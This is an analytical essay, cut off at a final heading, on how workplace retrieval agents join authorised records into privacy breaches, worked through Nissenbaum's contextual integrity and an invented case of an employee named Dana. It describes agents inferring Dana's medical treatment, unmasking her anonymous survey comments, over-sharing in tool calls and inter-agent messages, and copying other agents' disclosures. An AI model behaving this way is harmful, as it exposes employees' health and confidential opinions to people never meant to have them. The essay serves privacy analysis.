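# Contextual integrity failures when retrieval agents join records across organisational domains

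## How retrieval agents read across an organisation's records

A retrieval agent is an AI system that chooses and runs searches over several data stores, reads the results, and writes an answer or takes an action. Employers connect such agents to their mail, files, chat messages and databases so that staff can ask for something in ordinary language and let the agent work out where to look.

Organisations keep those records apart for practical reasons. Payroll holds salaries to pay people, and the security desk logs door badges to know who is in the building. Each is an organisational domain, meaning a part of an organisation, or a separate organisation, that holds records for its own purpose and under its own rules. Staff could always read across domains when their accounts allowed it, but they needed time and a reason to look. A retrieval agent does it as a routine step in answering some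 other question.

The privacy problem begins when the agent joins what it has read, combining records from two or more sources because they concern the same person. A join can reveal a fact about someone that no single record contains, and the agent may then give that fact to a colleague who was never meant to have it. This can happen without an attacker or a permission failure, because every access can be an authorised read, one that the permission system allows for the user or agent making it. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, explains why the result can still be a breach of privacy.

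### From a request to an answer

A retrieval agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), an agent differs from a chatbot in that its model works in a loop, reasoning about a goal, choosing an action, observing the outcome, and repeating until it has finished the task.

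Suppose a manager asks for a staffing plan for the coming quarter. The model receives the request and a list of tools, such as a calendar lookup, a file search and a database query. It proposes a call to one of them, with the search terms filled in. The surrounding software, known as the runtime, executes the call and adds the results to the context window, the text the model can consider at one time. The model reads the longer text and either proposes another search or writes the plan. Some agents then email the plan or post it in a channel.

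*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that an agent places information from different owners and trust domains into one context window. An expense claim and a survey comment may be stored in different systems with different readers, but once the agent has retrieved both, the model can compare them as easily as two sentences in the same document.

The user sees little of this process. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, agents with more autonomy write their own queries, choose which sources to join and retrieve more than they return, and nobody inspects each step. Vendors promote this breadth as their products' main selling point. *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a workplace search feature, describes a model trained to look across multiple sources and gives the example of a client briefing drawn from Slack messages, emails,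 call notes and support tickets. Employees can also be the subject of such a search. Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* includes a sample request, meant for performance reviews, for discussions and documents about a particular employee's projects.

### Documents, databases and connectors

The usual way to find documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant text and the model writes its answer from it. In the standard method, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes it, software first splits each document into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to passages with similar meanings. It stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts that into an embedding too, finds the nearest chunks and puts them in the context window with the question.

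Microsoft builds an index of this kind, which it calls a semantic index, for every customer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents, mail and chat. One level covers the organisation's text files in SharePoint, a shared file store, and another covers each user's personal material, such as their mailbox. In Microsoft's example, a user searches for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the index widens the search to related words such as "elated" and "excited". In the same way, a search for staff availability could return a message about a hospital appointment that never uses the word "availability". A further layer, Work IQ, connects information across conversations, meetings, files and people, and Microsoft turns it on by default for users with the add-on licence.

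Databases work differently because the answer to a question may not exist as text. Ahmed gives the example of asking how many open orders a customer has. The model has to translate the question into a formal query, identify the right customer record, and summarise the number that the database returns. Databases also need more detailed permissions. Document systems commonly control whether a user may open a whole document, while a database may need separate permissions for the person or company named, the business area and the individual field. A manager might be allowed to see the dates of someone's leave but not the column that gives the reason. Translating a question into a query does not check these permissions. In a small synthetic test of 21 questions, an agent that only translated and ran each query broke the access policy seven times, while a version with a policy check and other validation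 steps never did.

A connector is software that links an agent to a store such as Slack or SharePoint. It logs in to the store, passes on the agent's search and returns the results. Some connectors search live. Anthropic, for example, keeps no index of the services that its enterprise search connects to. Other connectors copy content in advance. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a setup in which an administrator logs in once with privileged credentials, the connector indexes content from across the workspace, and a copy of the original access permissions determines what each user can see. The connector refreshes the content and permissions every hour.

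Google Cloud offers both designs in Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. Live queries need no extra storage but may give poorer results, whereas copying improves the search but takes space and time. Copying also makes access depend on when the connector last fetched the permissions. Customers can schedule full updates of user and group data at intervals from 30 minutes to seven days, so someone who changes jobs may keep their old access for a while. When a customer loads data from its own Google storage, Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* instructs administrators to switch on access control and supply the list of permitted readers themselves.

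### Whose permissions apply

The records an agent can open depend on the account it uses. The common default is delegated access, in which the agent acts for the signed-in user and can open only what that user can open. Microsoft applies this rule to Copilot, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes the same rule for searches of connected workplace apps. In Microsoft's platform for custom agents, the user logs in and the platform exchanges the user's digital token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions.

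Delegated access keeps the agent out of other people's private files, but it does not limit the agent to what the task requires. The manager who wants a staffing plan can probably open thousands of items unrelated to staffing, and so can the agent. *Agent identity*, documentation from the workplace search vendor Glean, describes an agent that inherits an executive's entire access when the task needs only a fraction of it.

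Glean's remedy is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. An administrator decides what the account may open, and the agent has exactly that access whoever starts it. An agent with a narrow service account can open less than the manager could, while one with a broad account can show a junior employee material that they couldn't open with their own login.

One person builds a shared agent, and many people use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* states that, for each app, the builder chooses between the account of whoever runs the agent and a shared connection that the agent owns. An agent deployed in Slack has to use shared connections because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in. If the builder has used a personal account for the shared connection,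 colleagues who invoke the agent may reach the builder's data, so OpenAI recommends a service account. Microsoft warns of the same exposure in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, where the default settings let builders supply their own credentials.

One of Microsoft's agent toolkits uses a stricter design, in which the agent can read an item only if both the agent and the user have permission to read it. This removes the mismatch between the user's permissions and the agent's, but it does not address cases where the user is entitled to open every record involved, as with the manager and the staffing plan.

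### Data outside the final answer

A chatbot with no access to outside data has one obvious place for a privacy check, the reply. For an agent, a check on the reply comes late. Lahjouji and Colaco list what sensitive data passes through first: the query, the retrieved rows, the arguments the agent sends to a tool, and its working notes. A search that pairs an employee's name with "oncology" discloses something to anyone who can read the search log, even if the search finds nothing and the final answer contains nothing sensitive.

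Agents also tend to send more information than the next step needs. *ToolMinimize* (2026) identifies over-sharing in tool calls as the most pervasive threat at the boundary between agents and tools. An agent that delegates a subtask to another typically passes along the full conversation, although the subtask may need only a small part of it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found in controlled tests that systems that retrieved documents tended to leak information often but only partially, while leakage through tools depended heavily on which outputs an observer could see.

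*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which several agents work together, provides the largest measurement of the gap. It covers 4,979 recorded runs with five models in healthcare, finance, legal and corporate settings. Privacy violations appeared at a rate of 27.2% in final outputs and 68.8% in messages between agents, and an audit of outputs alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations. A single agent has no such messages to leak, so the figures do not apply directly to a simple workplace search. A violation in an internal message does not always reach a human reader, but it does reach another agent, which may have different permissions or pass the material on.

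Memory prolongs the exposure because an agent can save a finding and bring it up in another session. OpenAI keeps the memory of its workspace agents separate for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack the memory belongs to the channel, so runs for different members use the same store. Administrators can also obtain traces of every run, which help investigators but create another place where joined facts may be stored.

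Limiting an agent's actions does not necessarily limit the information it retrieves. OpenAI lets builders forbid particular requests, such as searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may still return an email containing that word.

### The staffing plan

In an invented case, a manager of a team of nine asks a retrieval agent for a staffing plan for the next quarter, showing how many people will be at work each week and where the gaps are. The agent has delegated access, so it can open whatever the manager can open, including four stores of records, each from a different organisational domain.

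| Store | Who keeps it, and why | What the manager may read | Entries that matter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave calendar | Human resources, to track entitlement and arrange cover | Names, job titles, start dates and dates of leave, without reasons | Dana, a senior analyst, took four single days off last quarter, all Tuesdays, three weeks apart, and has booked four more in the same pattern |
| Expense claims | Finance, to repay costs | The team's claims and receipts, which the manager approves | Dana claimed parking on three of the Mondays before those Tuesdays, at a hospital car park across the road from a client's office |
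| Badge log | Building security, to know who is inside in an emergency | Times at which team members enter and leave | Dana left at about two o'clock on those Mondays, and came in after eleven on the Wednesdays that followed the leave |
| Anonymous staff survey | The staff engagement office, to gauge morale | Comments without names, each response marked with job title and length of service | A senior analyst with five to ten years' service writes of repeatedly missing the Tuesday planning meeting, and in a second comment accuses the manager of favouritism |

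Dana has not told the manager about any illness. The survey invitation promised staff that managers would not learn who had written what.

None of the stores contains a diagnosis, but the leave dates, parking receipts and badge times together suggest that Dana is having medical treatment every three weeks. This is not proof, because Dana had a client to visit across the road from the hospital. Dana's survey answers can be identified with more certainty. The calendar lists two senior analysts with five to ten years' service, and only Dana was regularly away on Tuesdays, so Dana wrote the response about the missed meetings and the comment about favouritism.

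## What contextual integrity says

In the staffing example, the manager had permission to open all four stores, so nobody broke an access rule. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory, the test is instead whether information about Dana moved in a way that fits the setting it came from.

Nissenbaum first proposed the theory to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. Video cameras and shopper cards mostly capture what anyone nearby could have seen, so theories that protected only secret facts or private places could not explain the objections. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum borrowed from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that society has separate spheres, each with its own rules about who should get what. She argued that information has such rules too. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may properly reveal in a setting, and norms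 of distribution cover where the information may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates appropriateness with medicine, where it is fitting for a patient to share a physical condition but not a salary. A doctor who repeats the condition to the patient's employer breaks a norm of distribution.

In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) defined an information norm as a rule of a social context that fixes who may pass what kind of information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. She argued that privacy is a right to have information about oneself flow appropriately, not a right to control that information or to keep other people away from it.

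### Contexts and the five parameters

A context is a part of social life with its own roles, activities, kinds of information and purposes. Healthcare has physicians and patients, examinations and blood tests, and symptoms and diagnoses, and its purposes are to cure disease and relieve pain. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, treats purposes as the essence of a context and regrets giving them too little emphasis in earlier work. She also warns against thinking of contexts as places. Hospitals are associated with healthcare, but a building does not define a context, so Dana's receipt from a hospital car park was originally an ordinary travel expense.

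Norms come from law, religion, custom, ethics, practical need and sometimes fashion. Many are unwritten. Most people know not to ask colleagues what they earn. A tax authority may demand the same figure, however, and Nissenbaum does not think people sacrifice privacy by providing it.

A complete norm specifies five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, and the sender and recipient are the parties it passes between. The information type is what the information concerns. The transmission principle is the set of terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent, or as the law requires.

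When Dana submits parking claims, Dana is both subject and sender, and the manager is the recipient, in the role of approving the team's spending. The information type is a travel cost, and the transmission principle is that the manager will use the receipt to check the claim. The manager's role matters as much as the manager's identity. Under the theory, the same manager counts as a different recipient when browsing the same receipts to find out why Dana looks tired.

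Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum's best illustration is reciprocity. People on a street can usually see who is looking at them, and a video camera takes that ability away even if it records only what a passer-by could see. If we consider only the type of information, the camera changes nothing. People can interpret an incomplete description like this in different ways, so Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified. Two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin confirmed that such differences occur.

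### Judging a new practice

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out the current procedure in *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary that shares its title with the book. The evaluator identifies the context, describes the flow with the five parameters, finds the norms that govern it, and checks whether the flow conforms to them. If it does, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, there is a breach, which counts against the practice, but the evaluator must evaluate the practice further before condemning it. If no norm covers the flow, there is what Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call a lacuna, which needs the same further evaluation.

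The evaluation has three layers. The first covers who gains and who loses, including any shift in power between them. The second covers moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy. The third covers the purposes of the context itself, which is where the theory differs from an ordinary weighing of interests. An ordinary weighing could set an employer's real interest in hiring healthy people against each patient's interest in privacy. Nissenbaum adds that patients who expect their information to reach the wrong parties may lie to their physicians or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves healthcare as well as the individual patient. The same reasoning can support disclosure against a patient's interest in privacy, for instance when public health officials need reports of an infectious disease to stop it spreading.

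Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but if a new practice does better across the three layers, the evaluator should recommend it over the old norm. Her lecture slides, *Contextual Integrity*, accordingly give two definitions. The first approximation requires information flows to conform to entrenched (already established) norms, and the full definition requires them to conform to legitimate norms.

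Some joins would be acceptable under contextual integrity. For example, an agent might combine the leave calendar with project deadlines to warn managers about weeks when too few people will be at work. There may be no norm about that combination, but staff lose little by it because managers already plan around both, and the calendar is meant for arranging cover.

### Secrecy, consent and access control

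In Nissenbaum's view, a tenant who discloses their income to a building's owner loses no privacy, because owners normally receive that information from tenants. If privacy meant secrecy, every disclosure would reduce it, including this one. She thinks the secrecy view also does political damage, because it treats privacy as something people must constantly trade away for security, health or convenience.

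Contextual integrity treats consent as one possible transmission principle among many, whereas if privacy means control, the subject's consent decides whether a flow is acceptable. For example, US health authorities require physicians to report certain diseases whether or not the patient agrees. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how AI researchers use the theory, cite this as a flow that some patients will resent but that contextual integrity supports because it serves the values of public healthcare. Nissenbaum objects to consent notices on websites because they make any practice acceptable once the user has had the chance to refuse.

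Access control determines who may open a record. A priest is entitled to hear a confession, so an access rule would admit him. Repeating the confession to a neighbour would not break that rule, but Nissenbaum counts the disclosure as a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, which further evaluation could confirm or excuse. A retrieval agent is in a similar position when it writes its answer. The permission system has already approved the reads, but whether that approval extends to joining the records is a separate question.

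### Norms written as logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) translates part of the theory into formal logic so that software can reason about it. In the model, people hold roles and send each other messages, and each message carries some type of information about a subject. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) describes the resulting history as a sequence of actions and states, where each state records who holds which role and who knows what. Receiving a message can add to what someone knows.

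The norms are positive or negative. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, contains one that lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm permits a message only if a condition holds, as when HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A message *m* is acceptable when it satisfies at least one of the positive norms (P) and all of the negative norms (N) that apply to it:

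acceptable(*m*) = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

Conditions can refer to the past or the future. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law, forbids a bank to pass on a customer's personal information unless it notifies the customer. A press article on the 2006 work, which Shawn Duffy reposted to a web-standards mailing list, gives the rule in symbolic form. With the terms simplified, it runs:

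send(bank, outsider, data) → past: send(bank, customer, notice) *or* future: send(bank, customer, notice)

The arrow means "only if". Software can check whether the bank has already sent a notice, but at the moment of disclosure it can't determine whether the bank will send one later. Datta and colleagues conclude that access control alone cannot enforce such rules, and add audits that recheck the log as it grows. Human auditors have to judge some conditions, such as the purpose of a disclosure.

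Histories also matter for Dana's survey response. One could write the promise to staff as a negative norm, under which the agent may send the manager a comment only if the manager cannot work out who wrote it from the comment and everything already received. The remark about missed Tuesday meetings leaves two candidates on its own, but only one if the manager already has the leave calendar. A check that looks at each message separately would pass both. The logic can express this norm, but somebody still has to specify what the manager could work out.

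### The verdict on Dana's records

The table applies the five parameters to the four original flows and then to the two conclusions the agent can reach by joining them.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave calendar | Dana | Human resources | Manager, arranging cover | Dates of absence | For planning, without reasons |
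| Expense claims | Dana | Dana, through finance | Manager, approving spending | Travel costs | For checking and repaying the claim |
| Badge log | Dana | Building security | Manager, accounting for the team | Times of entry and exit | For use in an emergency |
| Staff survey | An unnamed senior analyst | Staff engagement office | Manager, learning about morale | Opinions | On the promise that authors stay unknown |
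| Joined: Dana is probably having treatment | Dana | Retrieval agent | Manager, planning staffing | Health | None that Dana accepted |
| Joined: Dana made the accusation | Dana, and the manager accused | Retrieval agent | The manager accused | A named employee's opinion | Contrary to the promise |

The calendar, the claims and the survey look ordinary when the manager reads each for its own reason. Reading the badge log is more doubtful. Security keeps the log for emergencies, so a manager who uses it to plan staffing has arguably departed from those terms before any records are joined, even if the permission system allows it.

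The treatment conclusion changes the information type, because dates, parking costs and door times have become a statement about an employee's health. A manager normally learns about an employee's health because the employee mentions it or because occupational health passes on a limited recommendation, and neither happened here. The survey case changes both the subject, who is now named, and the terms, because answers given anonymously are now linked to a person.

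The recipient stays the same only if the agent answers the manager privately. If the agent posts the plan in the team's channel with a note that Dana will be away for treatment, Dana's eight teammates, who never had access to the receipts, also become recipients.

Both conclusions breach existing norms, so they go on to evaluation, and both fail it. The manager gains very little, because the booked dates are enough to plan cover. Dana risks being passed over for work because of an illness, or treated coldly for a complaint made in confidence. The treatment conclusion is also unfair, since it may be false and Dana cannot correct a belief that nobody has mentioned. Identifying respondents also undermines the survey's purpose. A survey measures morale only while staff answer frankly, and they will stop doing so if they learn that a manager can identify them. This applies Nissenbaum's argument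 about patients and physicians to an office.

A staffing plan that marks Dana as absent on certain Tuesdays, without giving a reason, uses the calendar for its intended purpose. The case is less clear if the agent works out the treatment pattern but leaves it out of the plan. No person has received that information at that point, but an administrator who opens the trace of the run would become a recipient.

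### Overlapping contexts and disputed norms

An employer can span several contexts. Occupational health belongs to both medicine and employment, and their norms conflict when a manager asks whether somebody is fit to work. A project report hosted by CPS-VO, an online research network, acknowledges that the theory's notion of a norm is hard to define precisely. The researchers had been studying sub-contexts and came to suspect that sub-goals might be more basic.

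The 2006 logic avoids the overlap by assigning every role to exactly one context, as the course slides *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009) explain. The difficulty is then deciding which role somebody is playing. People change roles through the day. Dana's manager approves expenses in the morning and writes appraisals in the afternoon. A conscientious manager can keep the two roles at least partly separate. An agent with delegated access logs in once and can read whatever the manager may read in any role, so the separation disappears unless somebody builds it back in.

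*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over how much of the theory still applies to agents. One side would discard it, arguing that agents act in a space that has no well-defined norms yet. The other would keep the underlying intuition but change how people apply it. Dana's case favours keeping it, because the norms that decide the case, medical confidentiality and a promise of anonymity, are much older than agents. A case in which two agents negotiate on behalf of two employers might favour discarding the theory.

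Sometimes the parties disagree about the norm. Managers may think it fair to use badge times for planning, while staff may regard the same use as surveillance. Nissenbaum considers purposes the most important part of a context, but concedes that they are often also the most contested. For example, people who agree that healthcare should fight disease still argue over whether prevention matters more than cure. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreement on norms may require deliberation among groups such as researchers, government representatives and industry professionals. In a workplace, that deliberation would have to include staff.

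A related objection is that the theory favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum admits that her approach is conservative. She presumes that an established norm represents a compromise among many interests, reached over time, and so deserves protection until something better comes along. She acknowledges that critical theorists may call this naive and argue that practices last because they suit the powerful. She replies that the three-layer evaluation is as likely as any method to expose such a practice. But that depends on who carries out the evaluation. An employer that has let managers read badge logs for ten years can claim that this practice deserves the same protection, and the employer will often be the evaluator. Nissenbaum has since loosened the procedure by accepting that an evaluator can judge a new practice without finding an old one to compare it with.

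### Facts that nobody sent

Dana never told anyone at work about having treatment, so that information has no obvious sender. Nissenbaum's 2019 article addresses such facts with what she calls the data food chain, in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data. In a story she retells from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest remarks at a party that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest mentions having been that first person. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither remark is enough alone. The manager learns who wrote the survey comment in much the same way.

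Nissenbaum holds that a derived fact needs its own evaluation, and that how an analyst derived it has no bearing on whether it may flow to a particular recipient. Companies commonly assume that permission to hold data extends to whatever they infer from it. On this view, a shop that legitimately holds purchase records may work out from them that a customer is pregnant and treat the result like any other purchase record. Common sense tends to the opposite view, that the norms for pregnancy should also govern the records of vitamins and toiletries. Nissenbaum adopts neither view as a general rule.

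She compares this with fertiliser bombs. The ingredients are harmless and widely sold, but that doesn't justify making a bomb. After bombers used them, US regulators proposed that people buying large amounts should register. What people make from the ingredients can therefore justify restricting them, but it doesn't do so automatically. By the same reasoning, being allowed to see parking receipts doesn't entitle the manager to a conclusion about Dana's health, and the finance department doesn't have to treat every parking receipt as a medical record.

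The reply leaves two gaps. The five parameters describe information passing between parties, but a manager who guesses the truth alone from the receipts has received nothing new from anyone. Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded that she should. An agent's written answer looks more like a transmission, although an employer could argue that the agent is only a tool for the manager's own thinking.

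The other gap concerns what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as a mouse click or a bare set of coordinates. They have no meaning to people yet, so no norm applies to them. A badge reader records a card number and a time, and a norm about health applies only once someone reads the entry as "left early the day before a hospital visit". Nissenbaum regards this as a serious challenge. She argues that rival theories only postpone it, since they also need an account of why some data deserves protection, and she describes early work on considering the data's origin as well as the information type. An employer can use her theory to judge a conclusion that somebody has recognised, but it is much less useful for predicting which mundane records will lead to one.

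*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) builds on the theory to define a compositional privacy harm by three conditions: each step is lawful, each step is necessary to the outcome, and the outcome breaks the norms of the original setting with a real effect on the person. Dana's case doesn't fully meet the second condition, because the leave dates and parking receipts would still point to a hospital without the badge log. KC and colleagues set aside cases where a single company combines its own records, which they think data-protection law already addresses. They treat chains in which no company holds all the pieces at once as the hard cases. Contextual integrity covers both situations because its test is where information ends up and on what terms. It is also broader than the legal principle of purpose limitation.

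### How AI researchers apply the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine works that used contextual integrity to assess language models or to build privacy protections for them, and compared each with four tenets of the theory. Seven of the nine described flows with all five parameters. Only one consistently treated privacy as appropriate flow; the others relied on ideas such as leakage of sensitive data or sharing as little as possible. None used genuine norms as its standard, and none mentioned the evaluation procedure. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, find that research on human-computer interaction also tends to identify appropriate flows but rarely evaluates them.

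The nine works used statutes, surveys or the researchers' own judgement in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that law and norms can diverge: photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys record preferences, which may conflict with a norm that serves everyone, such as disease reporting. One of the works relied on eight annotators, and in another some of the authors did the rating. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask researchers who measure legal compliance or popular preference to describe their findings that way.

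Researchers have also defined context more narrowly, as the task in hand. One paper, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, explains the theory as the question of what information is appropriate to share while carrying out a certain task. In the staffing case, Dana's treatment schedule is relevant to the task because it would help to predict absences that Dana has not booked yet. A test of relevance might therefore permit the conclusion, although it breaches the norms about health at work. *Got a Secret?* (2026) raises a further objection to treating context as task framing. In its experiments, agents that saw other agents disclose information became more likely to disclose sensitive details themselves, so what an agent treats as appropriate depends partly on how other agents behave.

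Researchers disagree about who should apply the norms. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, criticise systems that encode a fixed set of norms, taken from legal codes, crowds or the designers' own views, because people use general-purpose models in so many different settings. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, instead proposes that an accountable authority decide in advance who ought to receive a document and attach a label that software can enforce mechanically. It argues that if a model makes this judgement each time, the decision varies with the model's output. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that such judgements shift when someone rephrases the question or reorders the answer options.

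For a single employer the second approach looks more workable, because there are fewer settings and somebody can be held responsible for the rules. The employer could decide, after consulting staff, that conclusions about an employee's health do not go to line managers, and revisit that rule when circumstances change. To enforce it in Dana's case, the software would have to recognise a conclusion about Dana's health when the agent draws it. Labelling each document would not be enough, because none of the four stores holds a document about Dana's health.

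## Whether permission to read each record permits joining them

Dana's manager could answer the charge of a privacy breach with a short argument:

1. The manager may read each of the records.
2. The agent has the manager's authority.
3. Whoever may read several records may combine them.
4. So the agent may combine these records.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "may" means the same thing throughout. Employers who use delegated access have in effect already accepted the first two premises, because the software gives the agent whatever access the manager has.

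### What permission to read covers

It is easy to check whether the manager may read a record, because permissions are set in advance. A manager who relies on them doesn't have to guess what colleagues would want. The employer also chose those permissions, so if it doesn't want managers to read the badge log, it can remove their access. Until then, it has little ground to complain about a manager who reads the log.

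A neighbour who has your key to water the plants can open every room in the house, but nobody would infer permission to go through your desk. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction for software. An agent's tools determine what it can do, while authorisation determines what it is allowed to do. They add that permission at one step does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone.

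If "may read" means only that the system will open the record, the premise is true of all four stores, but it doesn't establish what the manager ought to do with the records. "May read" could instead mean that the manager may read receipts to check claims and the calendar to arrange cover. The premise is then true of those two stores, but neither permission covers joining their records for some other purpose.

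### Authority given to a tireless searcher

People routinely act through assistants and tools. A manager who asks a clerk to go through receipts is as responsible for the result as if the manager had done it alone, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet needs its own permission to sort a column. Search software has been getting faster for decades without anyone losing the right to use it. Anyone who claims that an agent lacks the authority a slower clerk would have had needs to explain how fast the work must be before that authority is lost.

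One reply is that users rarely delegate all their authority to an agent. In Zhou and Zhang's account, a user who gives an agent a task grants it part of the user's authority, under stated conditions. The user names a goal and the agent picks the steps, which can affect which records it opens. The manager asked for a staffing plan, which the agent could have prepared from the leave calendar alone. This reply is a good objection to an agent that goes beyond its task, but it is much weaker when the manager asks the agent to look through everything about Dana.

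Michael Bargury's objection applies to that manager too. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells monitoring of corporate agents, and spoke to Fortune for an article by John (2026), *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. Bargury thinks the people who built permission systems designed them for humans and assumed that enough friction would deter the overly curious. Agents don't get frustrated or tired. John adds that an employee might need untold hours to find salaries or planned layoffs, and that the effort alone was often enough to protect that information. Bargury has a commercial interest in this argument, but an essay on online obscurity from Stanford CIS (2013) made a similar point years earlier. It observed that determined searchers with the right tools always find what they are looking for, while the need for great effort deters the less committed.

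On this view, when the employer opened the receipts to managers, it expected them to glance at the receipts once a month. It made no decision about software that might reread every receipt whenever a manager asks about staffing. The manager can reply that the permission set no limit on how often or how thoroughly the receipts could be read, and that a curious enough manager could always have spent a weekend reading them all.

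I think the reply one might make on the employer's behalf is only half right, because silence about agents neither grants nor refuses permission.

An old access setting is evidence of what the employer was willing to accept when searching was slow, but it is weaker evidence once searching takes almost no effort. The employer can fix this by reviewing its settings with agents in mind. The agent would then have the manager's authority, at least as far as the employer is concerned, but Dana, who handed in the receipts before there were agents to read them, would still have had no say.

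### Combining what one may read

A manager who reads the calendar in the morning and the receipts in the afternoon may notice a pattern without trying to. No one could obey a duty not to notice it, which lends appeal to the premise that anyone allowed to read each record may also combine them.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Skopek (2020) offers a more theoretical defence in *Untangling Privacy*. Skopek separates privacy losses, which depend on the outcome, from privacy violations, which depend on how somebody learned the information. The section "No Right Against Aggregation" opens with examples that include police who discover a person's sexual and political orientation by combining data about their public movements. Skopek thinks people often misdiagnose such cases as violations of privacy rights. By Skopek's distinction, Dana would have lost some privacy, but if each record reached the manager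 properly, it is hard to say who violated Dana's rights.

Brookings' *Databuse* similarly argues that combined data consists of things we have already disclosed, often in exchange for a benefit and often on the understanding that somebody would mine it. That describes a shopper with a loyalty card better than an employee. Dana had no such understanding when claiming the parking money, and the survey came with a promise to the contrary.

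The point about noticing excuses people more than software, because the manager can't help seeing a pattern, while an employer can decide what its agent looks for and reports. Some deliberate joins also look wrong even when a person makes them. Suppose a banker also sits on a public health board, and so may read both the bank's loan book and a cancer register. Few people would think the banker free to list the borrowers who have cancer. The borrowers have reason to object to the list itself, even if a defender would say that the wrong lies only in what the banker does next, such as calling in the loans. Once the list exists, the borrowers depend on the banker's restraint.

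#### Practical obscurity

The best-known legal authority against the premise is the US Supreme Court's decision in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company a state crime commission had described as dominated by organised crime. The FBI released the records of three of them after their deaths. The dispute was over the rap sheet of the fourth, Charles Medico, which compiled his history of arrests, charges and convictions. The requesters wanted only entries that were already on public record somewhere, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a compilation of them.

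The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary held in one place. It also wrote that a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". This privacy interest became known as practical obscurity, the protection information has when finding it takes an unrealistic amount of work.

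The ruling establishes that a compilation can be more private than its parts, even when anyone may read the parts, but not that compiling is wrong. The Court was deciding whether the government had to release the rap sheet to outsiders under freedom-of-information law, and a footnote distinguishes that question from privacy claims under tort law or the Constitution. It did not fault the FBI for keeping the rap sheet, or for sharing such records with banks and licensing officials as Congress had authorised. So the case helps Dana more if the agent posts its conclusion in the team's channel than if it tells only the manager. Even for releases to outsiders, Justice Blackmun was reluctant to make the protection categorical. *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (Vile, 2009) recounts his example of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud.

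*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) defines online information as obscure if it lacks one or more of four things that people need in order to find or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. These factors also apply well to an office. Permissions control only access, and the manager already had access to Dana's receipts. The agent changes the other three factors, which a permission check would not detect. It brings up receipts nobody was looking for, puts a name to an anonymous comment, and gives a car park's address a meaning by setting it beside some dates.

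Hartzog and Stutzman also suggest a duty to maintain obscurity, which lets people pass information on if they keep it about as obscure as it was when they received it. An employer with this duty could let managers approve receipts but would have to keep the receipts out of the agent's general search.

Not everyone thinks obscurity deserves this protection. Hartzog and Stutzman cite Heidi Reamer Anderson, who considers its loss minor compared with the benefits of transparency, and several scholars who believe the internet has already destroyed it. Even if it has, people may still be entitled to obscurity. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) warns that people get used to being observed, so a law that bases its thresholds on social norms will protect them less and less. A harder problem for Hartzog and Stutzman is that obscurity comes in degrees. An employer can use their definition to determine that the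 agent has made Dana's receipts less obscure, but not to decide how much less would be too much.

#### Aggregation

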